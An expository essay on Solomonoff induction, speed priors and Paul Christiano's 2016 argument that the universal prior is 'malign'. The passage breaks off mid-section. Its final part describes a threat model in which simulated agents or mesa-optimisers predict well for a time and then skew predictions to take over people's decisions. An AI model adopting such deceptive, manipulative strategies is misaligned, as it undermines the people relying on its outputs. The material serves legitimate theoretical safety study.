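# Agents inside the universal prior: Solomonoff induction, mesa-optimisers, and the speed and simplicity priors

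## How Solomonoff induction predicts by weighing all programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Given a string of bits, it assigns a probability to the next one by taking every computer program whose output begins with that string, giving short programs more weight than long ones, and averaging over what those programs print next. No real computer can carry this out, but theorists study it as an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power because it provably makes few errors on any data that a computer could have generated.

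In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that this average has a flaw. Some of the programs in it contain agents, and those agents could predict well for a while and then skew the predictions to serve their own goals. Whether he is right depends on what determines each program's weight and which errors the error guarantees still allow.

### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. Solomonoff induction uses one universal machine, U, as its reference computer and treats every program for U as a hypothesis about where the data come from. One program might print 0 forever. Another, far longer, might simulate the atmosphere from some starting state and print a 1 for each rainy day in Oslo. Each prints a definite string, which either matches the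 data or doesn't.

Nobody observes the whole history of the universe, as Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. A program that prints one observer's data therefore has to describe both the universe and the observer's location in space and time.

The standard choice for U reads its program and writes its output from left to right, and never erases anything. Such a machine needs a way to detect where one piece of its input ends and the next begins. If 101 and 1011 were both complete descriptions, the machine could not determine after reading 101 whether the description was finished. A prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, prevents this ambiguity. Lang's recipe turns any string into such a codeword by putting the string's length in front. For example, 10110 has five bits, and five in binary is 101. Because 101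 has three digits, three 1s go in front of it, followed by a 0 as a separator, which gives 111 0 101 10110. The machine counts three 1s before the 0, reads the next three bits as the number five, and then reads exactly five more. The codeword has twelve bits where the original had five, but the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, so for long strings it is small relative to the string.

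Now suppose that coin flips fill the input tape. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of L bits is 2^-L. If no program on the list is the beginning of another, no tape can begin with two of them, so all these chances add up to at most 1. That makes them usable as prior weights. The universal prior gives a string x the summed weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

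$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The asterisk means that anything may follow x. The sum counts only minimal programs, which no longer print x if you remove their last bit. Without that condition, the sum would count each program again every time extra bits were added to its end. M(x) is also the probability that U prints output beginning with x when coin flips supply the bits of its program.

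Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows that this preference for simplicity follows from treating all programs of equal length equally, and need not be assumed separately. Suppose every bit string of length 1,000 has the same weight. A 20-bit program leaves 980 bits free, so 2^980 of those strings begin with it. A 30-bit program leaves 970 bits free, so only 2^970 strings begin with it. The shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight because 1,024 times as many strings begin with it.

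The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The shortest program contributes the largest term to the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^-K(x).

We can also write the prior as an average over probability distributions, where each distribution ν that a program can describe gets weight 2^-K(ν). (This class is slightly wider than the computable distributions, for reasons given below.) The two forms agree up to a constant factor. The program form makes it easier to see where agents could hide, and the distribution form is easier to use in proofs.

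### Four programs and six bits

Solomonoff induction predicts using ordinary conditional probability. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), which is the weight of the programs that print x and then a 1, divided by the weight of all the programs that print x.

To keep the sums small, suppose that only four programs exist, with invented lengths. "Zeros" prints 0 forever. "Alternator" prints 01 over and over. "Switcher" prints 01 three times and then 1 forever. "Coin" copies the rest of its input tape, whose bits are coin flips, to the output. Coin is four bits long, and to print a given six-bit string it needs those six bits next on the tape, so its weight for that string is 2^-10. The first six bits of data are 010101, and the seventh is 0.

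| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Share before any data | Share after 010101 | Share after 0101010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 1/8 | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| Alternator | 5 | 1/32 | 14% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Switcher | 9 | 1/512 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Coin | 4 | 1/16 | 28% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The data 010101 rule out zeros. In units of 1/1,024, the remaining weights are 32 for alternator, 2 for switcher and 1 for coin, which total 35. Dividing each by 35 gives the posterior weights, which are the programs' shares of the total after the data are taken into account. Alternator prints 0 next, switcher prints 1, and coin gives each an equal chance, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 32.5/35, about 93%. The next bit is 0, which rules out switcher. A 1 would have ruled out alternator instead and raised switcher's posterior weight from under 6% to 80%.

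Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the general rule for hypotheses that assign probabilities to the next bit. After each bit, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Alternator starts with 16 times the weight of switcher, and it still has 16 times the weight after six bits. Evidence removes programs that predict badly, but it doesn't change the relative weight of two programs that have made the same predictions so far. Until their predictions differ, their relative weight depends only on their lengths.

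### How much total error the bound allows

Let μ be the distribution that really generates the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. Then for every string x,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. It holds in the distribution form because the average includes μ itself with weight 2^-K(μ), and the other terms cannot be negative. In the program form, the inequality holds up to a constant factor. In the toy mixture, if alternator generates the data, the weight of the data never drops below 1/32, however long the string is. Every bad prediction shrinks that weight, so the mixture can make only a limited number of them.

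Dominance leads to a limit on squared error in a few steps. It caps the ratio μ(x)/M(x) at 2^K(μ), so the natural logarithm of the ratio is at most K(μ) ln 2. The expected value of that logarithm is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the relative entropy, and it splits into one term for each bit predicted. For binary data each term is at least twice the squared gap between the mixture's probability for a 1 and the true one. So the squared gaps, summed over all time and averaged over the data that μ might produce, satisfy

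$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where x with the subscript "<t" stands for the bits before step t. In the program form the right-hand side gains a constant that does not depend on the data. Solomonoff himself gave the first result of this kind, 14 years after his original work, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts.

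Suppose the shortest program for the true source μ has 1,000 bits. The total expected squared error over an infinite future is then at most about 347. Each prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the squared error, so the expected number of such misses is below 34,700. The bound requires almost nothing of μ except that some program describes it.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. The total can stay below 347 whether the errors all come in the first few thousand steps or prediction is nearly perfect for a billion steps and then goes badly wrong. Rathmanner and Hutter state explicitly that the total bound gives no information about the nth prediction itself. They describe a source that emits a long simple sequence and then changes without warning to a complicated one. The bound still holds because the shortest program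 for such a source has to include the complicated part, which makes K(μ), and therefore the permitted error, large.

For simple sequences, we can say more about single steps. After n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a zero is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. K(n) does not rise steadily with n. M gives more probability to a zero after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because, as with switcher in the toy mixture, "print a million ones, then a zero" is a shorter program than the same thing with an arbitrary number in it. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that these probabilities are tiny and that the total bound limits how many such peaks there can be. Still, the mixture includes short programs that follow a pattern up to an easily described moment and then break it.

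*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) improves the bound by using the data already seen, and limits the error still to come. In the version that Rathmanner and Hutter state, the main term is K(μ|x), the length of the shortest description of the source μ given the data x. Their example is a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows errors in proportion to that million. After one copy of the picture, the remaining description is just "repeat it", and the bound on future error falls to almost nothing. But if the source is going to do something new, K(μ|x) stays large, however accurate past predictions were. Like the original bound, the improved one limits the total error but doesn't show when the errors will occur.

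The sum also weights all steps equally, so a large error on an unimportant bit uses up as much of the total error allowed as an equal error on an important one.

### Running time, incomputability and the choice of machine

The formula for M(x) depends on a program's length and what it prints, but not on how many steps it takes. A 200-bit program that runs for 10^100 steps before printing its first bit has exactly the same weight as a 200-bit program that prints immediately. So a program that simulates an entire universe from its first moment just to print the readings of one thermometer can still have a large weight, if the universe's laws and the directions to the thermometer are short. Other priors, from 1973 onwards, do penalise running time.

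Nobody can compute M, partly because it ignores how long programs take to run. To add up the weights, one must know which programs eventually print x. A program that has run for a million years without output might still print x or might never print anything, and no general method can tell which. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-L each time a program of L bits prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one never learns how far below M(x) it still is. Some programs also print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). The class of distributions therefore has to be slightly wider than usual, to include those whose probabilities can sum to less than 1.

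Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both increase as the computation runs, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall, and a later estimate may be further from the true value than an earlier one.

Program lengths also depend on the choice of the universal machine U. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator, a constant that doesn't depend on the data. A constant of 100 bits can multiply a weight by up to 2^100, about 10^30, so the choice of machine can matter a lot, although people often conclude that it hardly does. In the toy mixture, if the machine is one on which switcher takes five bits and alternator nine, the mixture gives 93% to a 1 after 010101.

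Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice matters only for short strings, and that one can put all of existing science in front of the data, which makes every string long. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less easily satisfied. The constant stays fixed if one first picks two machines and then looks at longer and longer strings. If one starts from a given string and picks the machines afterwards, the difference in its complexity can be anything at all. He adds that for any two versions of the predictor there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. (These must be exceptional sequences. On data from a computable source, every version converges to the true probabilities with probability 1.)

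Sterkenburg's main target is the claim that Solomonoff found a universal method of prediction. He starts from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing its probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's theory on a rigorous footing, relaxed the requirement that the predictor be computable, and required only that its probabilities can be approached from below. M meets this weaker requirement, but the predictions made from it do not, because they are ratios of M's values. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

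He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, and one can define the same class of priors without the link to short descriptions. He sees little use in treating M as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, since any computable method counts as an approximation on a suitably chosen machine. He cites a dilemma that the philosopher Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the charge of incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and the charge of machine-dependence by pointing to convergence in the long run. They can't give both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge.

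These criticisms seem right about the name "universal". Dominance and the error bound are theorems and still hold, and M is still well defined, so we can ask whether agents control its predictions. But the dependence on U does affect arguments that some programs outweigh others, because these arguments compare particular program lengths, and a translator of a few hundred bits can reverse the comparison.

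### Two ways for an optimiser to get in

The sum in M(x) runs over every program, and some programs contain agents. In this literature, a consequentialist is an agent that has preferences and chooses its actions for their effects, rather than someone who holds the ethical theory of that name. Consequentialists can enter the mixture in two ways.

One route, the one in Christiano's argument, is for agents to arise inside a world that a program simulates. The program consists of laws of physics, a starting state, and an instruction for which part of the world to read as output. The program itself has no aims, but given enough steps, life and eventually minds may evolve in that world. If those minds work out which part of their world is read as output, they can set it as they please, and their choices become the program's predictions. The agents add almost nothing to the program's length, because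 they evolve in the simulation and the program doesn't have to describe them. Their evolution takes an immense amount of running time, which the universal prior ignores.

On the other route, the program is itself the optimiser. It has an objective, searches through possible outputs and prints the one that scores best. The terms for this case come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper about machine learning. In that field, a training procedure, which the paper calls the base optimiser, searches through the possible settings of a neural network for one that does well on a task. The resulting network usually doesn't optimise anything. An image classifier, for example, has a low error rate because of its training, not because it searches for ways to lower its error. But a trained network could run a search of its own. It would then be a mesa-optimiser,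 and its objective might differ from the one used in training.

Solomonoff induction involves no training, but conditioning on data plays a similar role because it eliminates programs that predict badly and keeps the rest, regardless of how they work internally. The term mesa-optimiser therefore also applies to any program that survives this selection and searches for outputs that score well on an objective of its own. Its code must specify both the search procedure and the objective, which adds to its length, whereas a program that simulates a world needs almost no extra code for the agents that evolve there. However, the mesa-optimiser can produce output without first simulating billions of years of evolution.

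An optimiser on either route could act like switcher in the toy mixture and match the data for as long as that serves its goals. Until it stops, it fits the data as well as an honest program, one that predicts by modelling how the data arise, so the shorter of the two gets more weight.

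## Priors that penalise running time, 1973–2016

Nobody can compute the universal prior, because one can never stop waiting for slow programs. With a penalty on running time, a program's weight shrinks the longer it runs, so one can stop at some point and know that the programs still running would add very little weight. Computer scientists began to count running time as well as length for this reason, not to keep agents out of the predictions.

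Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the best-known prior of this kind, partly because of problems he saw with the universal prior. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes the universal prior as infeasible in practice because it is incomputable. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which clashes with the ordinary idea of simplicity. He also hoped to learn something about physics. He argued that if a resource-limited computation produces our universe, the universe probably won't last many times longer than it already has, and beta decay only looks random. In a message that Marchal (2002) quoted in the mailing-list reply *Re: colt*, he also predicted that large-scale quantum computation wouldn't work well.

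### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published a search method in 1973 that already contains a trade-off between program length and running time. To find a program that prints a given string x, the method runs all programs in parallel, so that one that runs forever can't block the others. A program of L bits gets a 2^-L share of the computing time. A ten-bit program therefore gets about a thousandth of the time, so if it needs T steps on its own, the search finds its answer after roughly 1,000 × T steps.

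Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Frontier Search*, give the bound on the search's running time as 2^(L+1) × T, times a normalising constant no larger than 1, where L and T are the length and running time of the fastest program that solves the problem. The multiplier depends on the program's length but not on its running time, so the search is asymptotically as fast as the program. However, the multiplier is about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, which makes the search impractical. Hutter (2000), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a different method that reduces the multiplier to 5 but introduces some additive terms.

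A simpler version of Levin's search works in phases. Phase i takes every program of up to i bits and runs it for 2^(i-L) steps, where L is its length. In phase 10, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a nine-bit program gets two. The next phase starts all the programs again with twice as many steps each. (The restarts waste only a constant factor, because each phase takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.)

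A program of L bits that needs t steps to print x first succeeds when i reaches L + log t, with the logarithm taken to base 2. The smallest value of this sum over all programs is the Levin complexity of x:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\big[\,\text{length}(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\big]$$

This formula penalises one extra bit of length as much as a doubling of running time. If two programs have the same score and one is m bits shorter, the shorter one runs 2^m times as long.

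Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. One can check whether Kt(x) is at most 40 by running every program of up to 40 bits for at most 2^40 steps, which takes an enormous but finite amount of computation.

Levin's trade-off between program length and running time can be adjusted. Sun and colleagues suggest raising the length to a power greater than 1 when one wants a compact description and doesn't mind waiting for it. If the program will run repeatedly, they suggest a power below 1, which penalises extra bits less and gives speed more weight.

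### Schmidhuber's speed prior

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the report behind his 2002 paper, Schmidhuber kept Levin's phases but removed the problem to be solved. The resulting algorithm, FAST, goes through the phases forever and writes down whatever the programs print. It produces each computable string as quickly as the fastest program for that string, up to a constant factor. By contrast, an algorithm that lists all strings in order of size takes at least about n × 2^n steps to reach a string of n ones.

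Schmidhuber then assumed that all the data the most efficient method cannot produce within time t together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. The 2002 paper expresses this by assigning a cumulative probability of 1/n to data that need more than O(n) resources, where O(n) means at most some constant times n. Schmidhuber argues that whatever machine generates our data probably has limited resources. He also assumes that a deterministic computation produces the data, whereas Solomonoff assumed only that their probabilities are computable.

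Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so under this assumption it should get half the weight. That gives the definition of Schmidhuber's speed prior:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that print output beginning with x in phase i.

The factor 2^-i includes a second penalty for program length, as Schmidhuber's procedure for sampling strings from the prior shows. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and gives the universal machine a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. Whenever the machine reads a new bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose that bit and halves the budget.

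Under this procedure, each bit of an L-bit program lowers the program's probability twice. The coin flips produce the right L bits with probability 2^-L. The budget also halves L times, so it must start at about 2^L times the t steps that the program needs, which has a probability of roughly 2^-L / t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2^(-2L) / t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this form is right up to a constant factor. They compare Schmidhuber's prior with one of their own, which charges for length only once:

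$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

This prior is the universal prior with each program's weight divided by its running time. We can call it the Kt prior, because each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Levin score.

### One comparison under three rules

Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2^80 steps to print the data, while program B has 150 bits and takes 2^20 steps.

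| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone: 2^-L | 2^-100 | 2^-150 | A, by a factor of 2^50 |
| Kt prior: 2^-L / t | 2^-180 | 2^-170 | B, by a factor of 2^10 |
| Schmidhuber's prior: 2^(-2L) / t | 2^-280 | 2^-320 | A, by a factor of 2^40 |

Program B is 50 bits longer than program A, but its running time is shorter by 60 doublings (a factor of 2^60). A prior that depends only on length favours A. The Kt prior treats one extra bit as equal to one doubling of running time, so it favours B. Schmidhuber's prior treats one extra bit as equal to two doublings. The 50 extra bits then equal 100 doublings, more than the 60 that B saves, so this prior favours A.

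Schmidhuber's speed prior therefore ranks the slow program first, by a factor of about a trillion. It penalises running time more than the universal prior does, but it also penalises length more, and the ranking of two programs depends on the ratio of these penalties. If programs are weighted by 2^-L / t^c, where c sets how much time matters, the universal prior has c = 0 and the Kt prior has c = 1. The speed prior's weights are the squares of the weights for c = 1/2, so it ranks programs in the same order as they do. Between A and B, the slow program ranks first when c is below 5/6, and the fast one ranks first when c is above it.

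These figures depend on the choice of machine, as all program lengths do. B leads by only ten bits under the Kt prior, and a different universal machine could easily eliminate that lead.

Under a time penalty, the programs' relative weights also depend on how much data they have printed so far. Under the universal prior, two programs keep the same relative weight as long as both predict correctly. A time penalty can change it because t counts all the steps taken to print the data so far, and so keeps growing. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits and a 150-bit program takes n steps. Under the Kt prior, the slow program loses half its weight relative to the fast one each time the data double in length, and the fast one overtakes it after 2^50 bits.

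Schmidhuber proved for his prior, and Filan and colleagues for theirs, that if some program prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, then the combined share of all programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) goes to zero as n grows. The proof for the Kt prior is short. Programs that need more than g(n) steps have a total weight of at most 1/g(n), and the fast program, which is L bits long, has a weight of at least 2^-L / f(n). The ratio of the first weight to the second is at most 2^L × f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero if g grows faster than f.

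But the "grows faster" condition matters in that theorem. Suppose A spends its 2^80 steps on preparation and then prints one bit per step, and B does the same after 2^20 steps. A prepares only once, so its total running time barely changes as it prints, while B's keeps rising in proportion to the data. After about 2^30 (a billion) bits, B's running time has doubled ten times, which eliminates its lead under the Kt prior, and from then on A is ahead. This kind of time penalty heavily penalises programs that are slow at every step, but in the long run it penalises a program much less for doing an immense amount of work before its first output.

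### How well these priors predict

Any guarantee for a speed prior needs a stronger assumption about the data than Solomonoff's, which requires only that some program describe the source. Filan and colleagues assume that the source is estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the probability of any string, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the string's length, n. The assumption covers a source that needs n³ steps but excludes one that needs 2^n.

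Before their paper, the only guarantee for Schmidhuber's prior applied to data from a source very similar to that prior. Their results for the two priors are as follows.

| | Kt prior | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Grow with log n | Grow with log n |
| Extra loss on random data from a source estimable in polynomial time | At most of order √(n log n) | No useful bound proved |
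| Time to approximate the prior for any string | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| The same, along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Exponential | Polynomial |

For deterministic data, a short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence and takes n² steps to print n bits, it has run for about 2^40 steps after a million bits, so the Kt prior gives those bits a weight of at least 2^-140. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit is wrong only when the true bit has at most half of the remaining weight, so each error at least halves the weight of the data. The predictor can therefore make at most 140 errors in a million predictions.

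With the universal prior, the limit would be 100 errors over the infinite future. Under the Kt prior, the limit rises by two each time the data double in length, so the permitted errors get rarer but the guarantee doesn't cap their total. For Schmidhuber's prior, the same calculation gives a limit of 240 errors in the first million bits, because the 100 bits count double.

Random data separate the two priors. Here Filan and colleagues compare the predictor with one that knows the true source. The extra loss is at most

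$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$$

where L_n is the loss that even the informed predictor suffers over n steps, and D_n, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the prior's, grows only with log n. If the data are fair coin flips, the informed predictor is wrong half the time, and the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n). Spread over n predictions, it shrinks towards nothing.

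The proof breaks down for Schmidhuber's prior because that prior penalises a program's length twice. A program that prints n particular coin flips must contain them, so it is at least about n bits long. A single penalty for n bits is a factor of 2^-n, which is exactly the probability that a fair coin gives to those flips, but the double penalty is 2^(-2n). The shortfall, measured in bits, grows in proportion to n, and the resulting bound permits an error at every step. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds, but they don't prove this, so Schmidhuber's prior may still predict random data well.

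### What it costs to compute them

The double penalty also makes Schmidhuber's prior far faster to compute. One can approximate either prior by running the phases of FAST until the remaining phases can't add much.

For Schmidhuber's prior, all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^-k to a string's weight. If a string has weight 2^-20 and an error of 1% is acceptable, 27 phases are enough, or about seven billion steps. For the Kt prior, the remaining programs can add much more. There are 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, and each might finish in as few as k + 1 steps, so their combined weight could be 1/(k+1). For the same string and accuracy, the method needs about 210 million phases, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

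Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. The proof applies Putnam's argument against universal learners to fast predictors. If a fast approximation to either prior existed, a fast program could use it to print a sequence that the approximation gets wrong at every step. But the approximation should make only logarithmically many errors on the output of any such program, which is a contradiction. More generally, a predictor that learns every sequence in some class of difficulty must lie outside that class.

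One way around this is to fix the class in advance. Filan and colleagues discuss a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time. The user has to choose the polynomial first, however, and the predictor can miss any source that needs a larger one. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) use hard limits instead of a gradual penalty in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They stop every program after a set number of steps and ignore programs above a set length, then train neural networks on what the remaining programs print. With a limit of 2^50 steps, program A would be excluded and B would receive no penalty for its running time. As the limits rise, this cut-off prior approaches the universal prior.

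*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) sets a similar limit on Schmidhuber's prior to make it finitely computable. It proposes running the prior on quantum computers, although Schmidhuber had used the same prior to predict that such computers would not work well.

All of this work aims to improve accuracy and computing time. It had some contact with AI safety by 2016, when Filan and colleagues thanked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in that field, for funding a workshop on Schmidhuber's prior. But their paper doesn't discuss agents or the possibility that a program might predict well for a while in pursuit of some other goal.

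### Too little penalty and too much

Setting c = 0 in the weight 2^-L / t^c removes the penalty on running time and gives the universal prior. This weight is useless for guiding a search because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a search guided by length alone never gets to the second program if the first never halts.

Raising c makes extra program length easier to justify. This is sensible up to a point, because some stored knowledge is useful enough to justify the bits it takes up. In limited time, a Go program that has learned to recognise good positions plays better than a shorter one that tries to work out every move from the rules.

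The extreme case is a prior that penalises only running time and ignores program length. Suppose a program has to answer 1,000 multiplication problems with six-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes 36 single-digit products and then the additions for each problem. A program that stores the 1,000 answers in a search tree can find the right one with about ten yes-or-no tests on the digits. This program is much longer, but the prior favours it because it is faster. It has no answer for a problem outside the original 1,000. If an entry for such a problem were added, the program would be equally fast whether the stored answer was right or wrong.

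The same thing happens when predicting a string. The fastest way to print n bits is to store them in the program and copy them out, one per step. For any data, one program copies the data followed by a 0, another copies the data followed by a 1, and both take the same time. If only speed counts, the two programs get equal weight, however regular the data have been.

Filan and colleagues explain that their guarantee works because the Kt prior falls short of the true probability by a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the data. If a factor of 2^n were allowed, the rule that gives every n-bit string probability 2^-n would meet the condition for every possible source, even though it always gives the next bit even odds.

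## The 2016 argument that agents inside short programs can steer predictions

Schmidhuber and the other designers of speed priors disliked slow programs because they make prediction take a lot of computation. Paul Christiano had a different worry about slow programs in his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He argued that some agents who evolve in simulated universes would want to influence anyone who bases decisions on the universal prior, and would probably succeed.

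Yudkowsky (2016) describes a related, slightly older idea in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A powerful AI simulates many copies of a second, distant AI, so that the second AI should conclude that it is probably one of the copies and expect whatever the simulator has planned. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing the problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version. In the essay on the universal prior, the manipulators are inside the hypotheses themselves.

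### Finding one camera in a universe

In Christiano's example, people in 2020 build a camera for an AI, condition the universal prior on the bits recorded so far, and use the predictions of later bits to make economically significant decisions.

A program that produces these bits by modelling the physical world has to specify the laws of physics, pick out Earth among the planets and the camera among everything on Earth, follow the camera as it moves, and describe how the sensor turns light into bits. Christiano expects such a program to be much shorter than existing compression programs, but long enough that some quite different program could be shorter.

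Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a longer exposition of the argument, replaces the camera with a person typing and lists four kinds of program that predict the next keystroke:

1. Simulate the typist and the immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth, and read off what the typist types.
3. Simulate the whole universe from its beginning, and read off what the typist types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and read off what the typist types in their simulation.

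Each program on the list does more computation than the one before, but it isn't necessarily longer. A snapshot of Earth has to record a great deal of detail, while the universe may have started in a simple state. Starting from the beginning of time could therefore save more bits than are needed to locate one typist in the result. Xu thinks the third program may well be shorter than the first two. The fourth could be shorter still if the other universe has simpler laws than ours and its inhabitants have already found the typist.

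Xu invents a programming language, python^10, to show how a program that takes a seemingly absurd detour, such as simulating one universe in order to look at another, can be the shortest one. The language is ordinary Python except that, outside quoted text, every letter and digit has to appear ten times in a row, or the language deletes it. A program that prints "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, because the five letters of the print command become 50. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. Writing exec in 40 letters, followed by the ordinary Python program in quotation marks, takes 66 characters.

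That saves only one character, but the saving grows quickly. For 200 letters of code, the direct version needs 2,000 letters and the exec version about 240. So the shortest python^10 program for almost any task is a Python program inside an exec command. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, these shortest programs would bypass it.

Xu suggests that another universe could do for the universal prior what exec does for python^10. The example shows that the shortest program for a task can go through a system with quite different properties. It doesn't show that the typist actually has such a shortcut through any universe.

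### From simple physics to a distorted prediction

The program in Christiano's argument specifies only a simple universe and a rule for reading bits out of it. Christiano expects consequentialists to appear somewhere in a huge lawful universe and gradually spread until they control most of it. He thinks specifying such a universe takes only a handful of bits, and guesses that Turing machines with two to four states can probably run universes rich enough for life. The reading rule can also be simple. If the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed local rule, the program might record the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

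Christiano's argument requires only that a reasonable fraction of simulated civilisations use science to fully understand the physics and initial conditions of their universe. He considers it likely that humans will do this for our universe within the next billion years. A civilisation that finds that a very short program describes its universe can infer that this universe has substantial weight in the universal prior, and that the state of certain places in it affects what the prior predicts.

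The agents have a reason to steer predictions if someone uses the universal prior to make decisions, because whoever controls the prior then controls those decisions. Xu gives the example of people who use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Agents who steered that prediction could have people write a program that serves the agents' values, or even one that brings the agents into existence in the new universe.

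The argument can hold even if most civilisations have no interest in such a project. If one civilisation in a thousand tries it, the weight behind the attempt is a thousand times smaller, a loss of about ten bits. Similarly, a civilisation that finds the project too demanding to attempt for certain can attempt it with a probability of 1%, which loses about seven bits. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim, because a single universe with interested agents is enough if its program is short compared with other programs that predict equally well.

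The agents might still lack a motive to steer predictions, because studying other universes would take computing power that they could use for things they value directly. Xu discusses this objection and replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others.

He also considers whether agents with opposed goals would cancel each other out, so that none of them would try. He answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, each could try with a probability of 1% and would get a hundredth of the resources on average. These replies are plausible, but they rest on guesses about the economics of civilisations that nobody has observed.

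In later discussion of the essay, Christiano himself raised a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody can run all these programs. People who use the universal prior would have to reason about it abstractly, so the agents would exist only as something those people think about. The agents have a reason to act only if their choices are correlated closely enough with what the people conclude about them. Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no agents reason this way. He thinks it is stronger if the people simulate the early history of some civilisations to check whether those civilisations commit to influencing the prior, because the commitment then has an ordinary causal effect on the prediction.

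Next, the agents have to find the output channel, which is the part of their world that the program reads. Christiano thinks they don't need to be told where it is, because they can work out which reading rules are simplest and write their message in many of the corresponding places at once. They can't control rules that started reading before they evolved, but a rule that waits an enormous time before it starts is barely longer, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Whether the agents could control enough of these channels became one of the main disputes over the argument.

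Christiano also describes how the agents decide what to write, in a passage that the blogger nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). The agents search the universes they care about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They look especially for people whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the agents' own universe, because they have the most leverage there. They pick one of these places at random, weighted by importance and leverage, and write out the bits they expect someone to observe there, probably after running simulations. Choosing places this way gives them an advantage that Christiano calls the anthropic update.

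Christiano later retold this argument as a story about our own descendants. They discover that physics is a Turing machine with, say, 22 states. They have already simulated vast numbers of other civilisations, of which perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. They use a tiny part of their resources to find the important predictions and encode the expected bits, though they never find out whether this worked. They might encode the bits in high-energy physics experiments or in huge structures that a simple rule would pick out.

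### Why good prediction raises the agents' weight

The agents are already part of the mixture, but to control its predictions they must keep their weight as the data rule out other programs. Christiano gives a short mathematical argument that, on average, they will.

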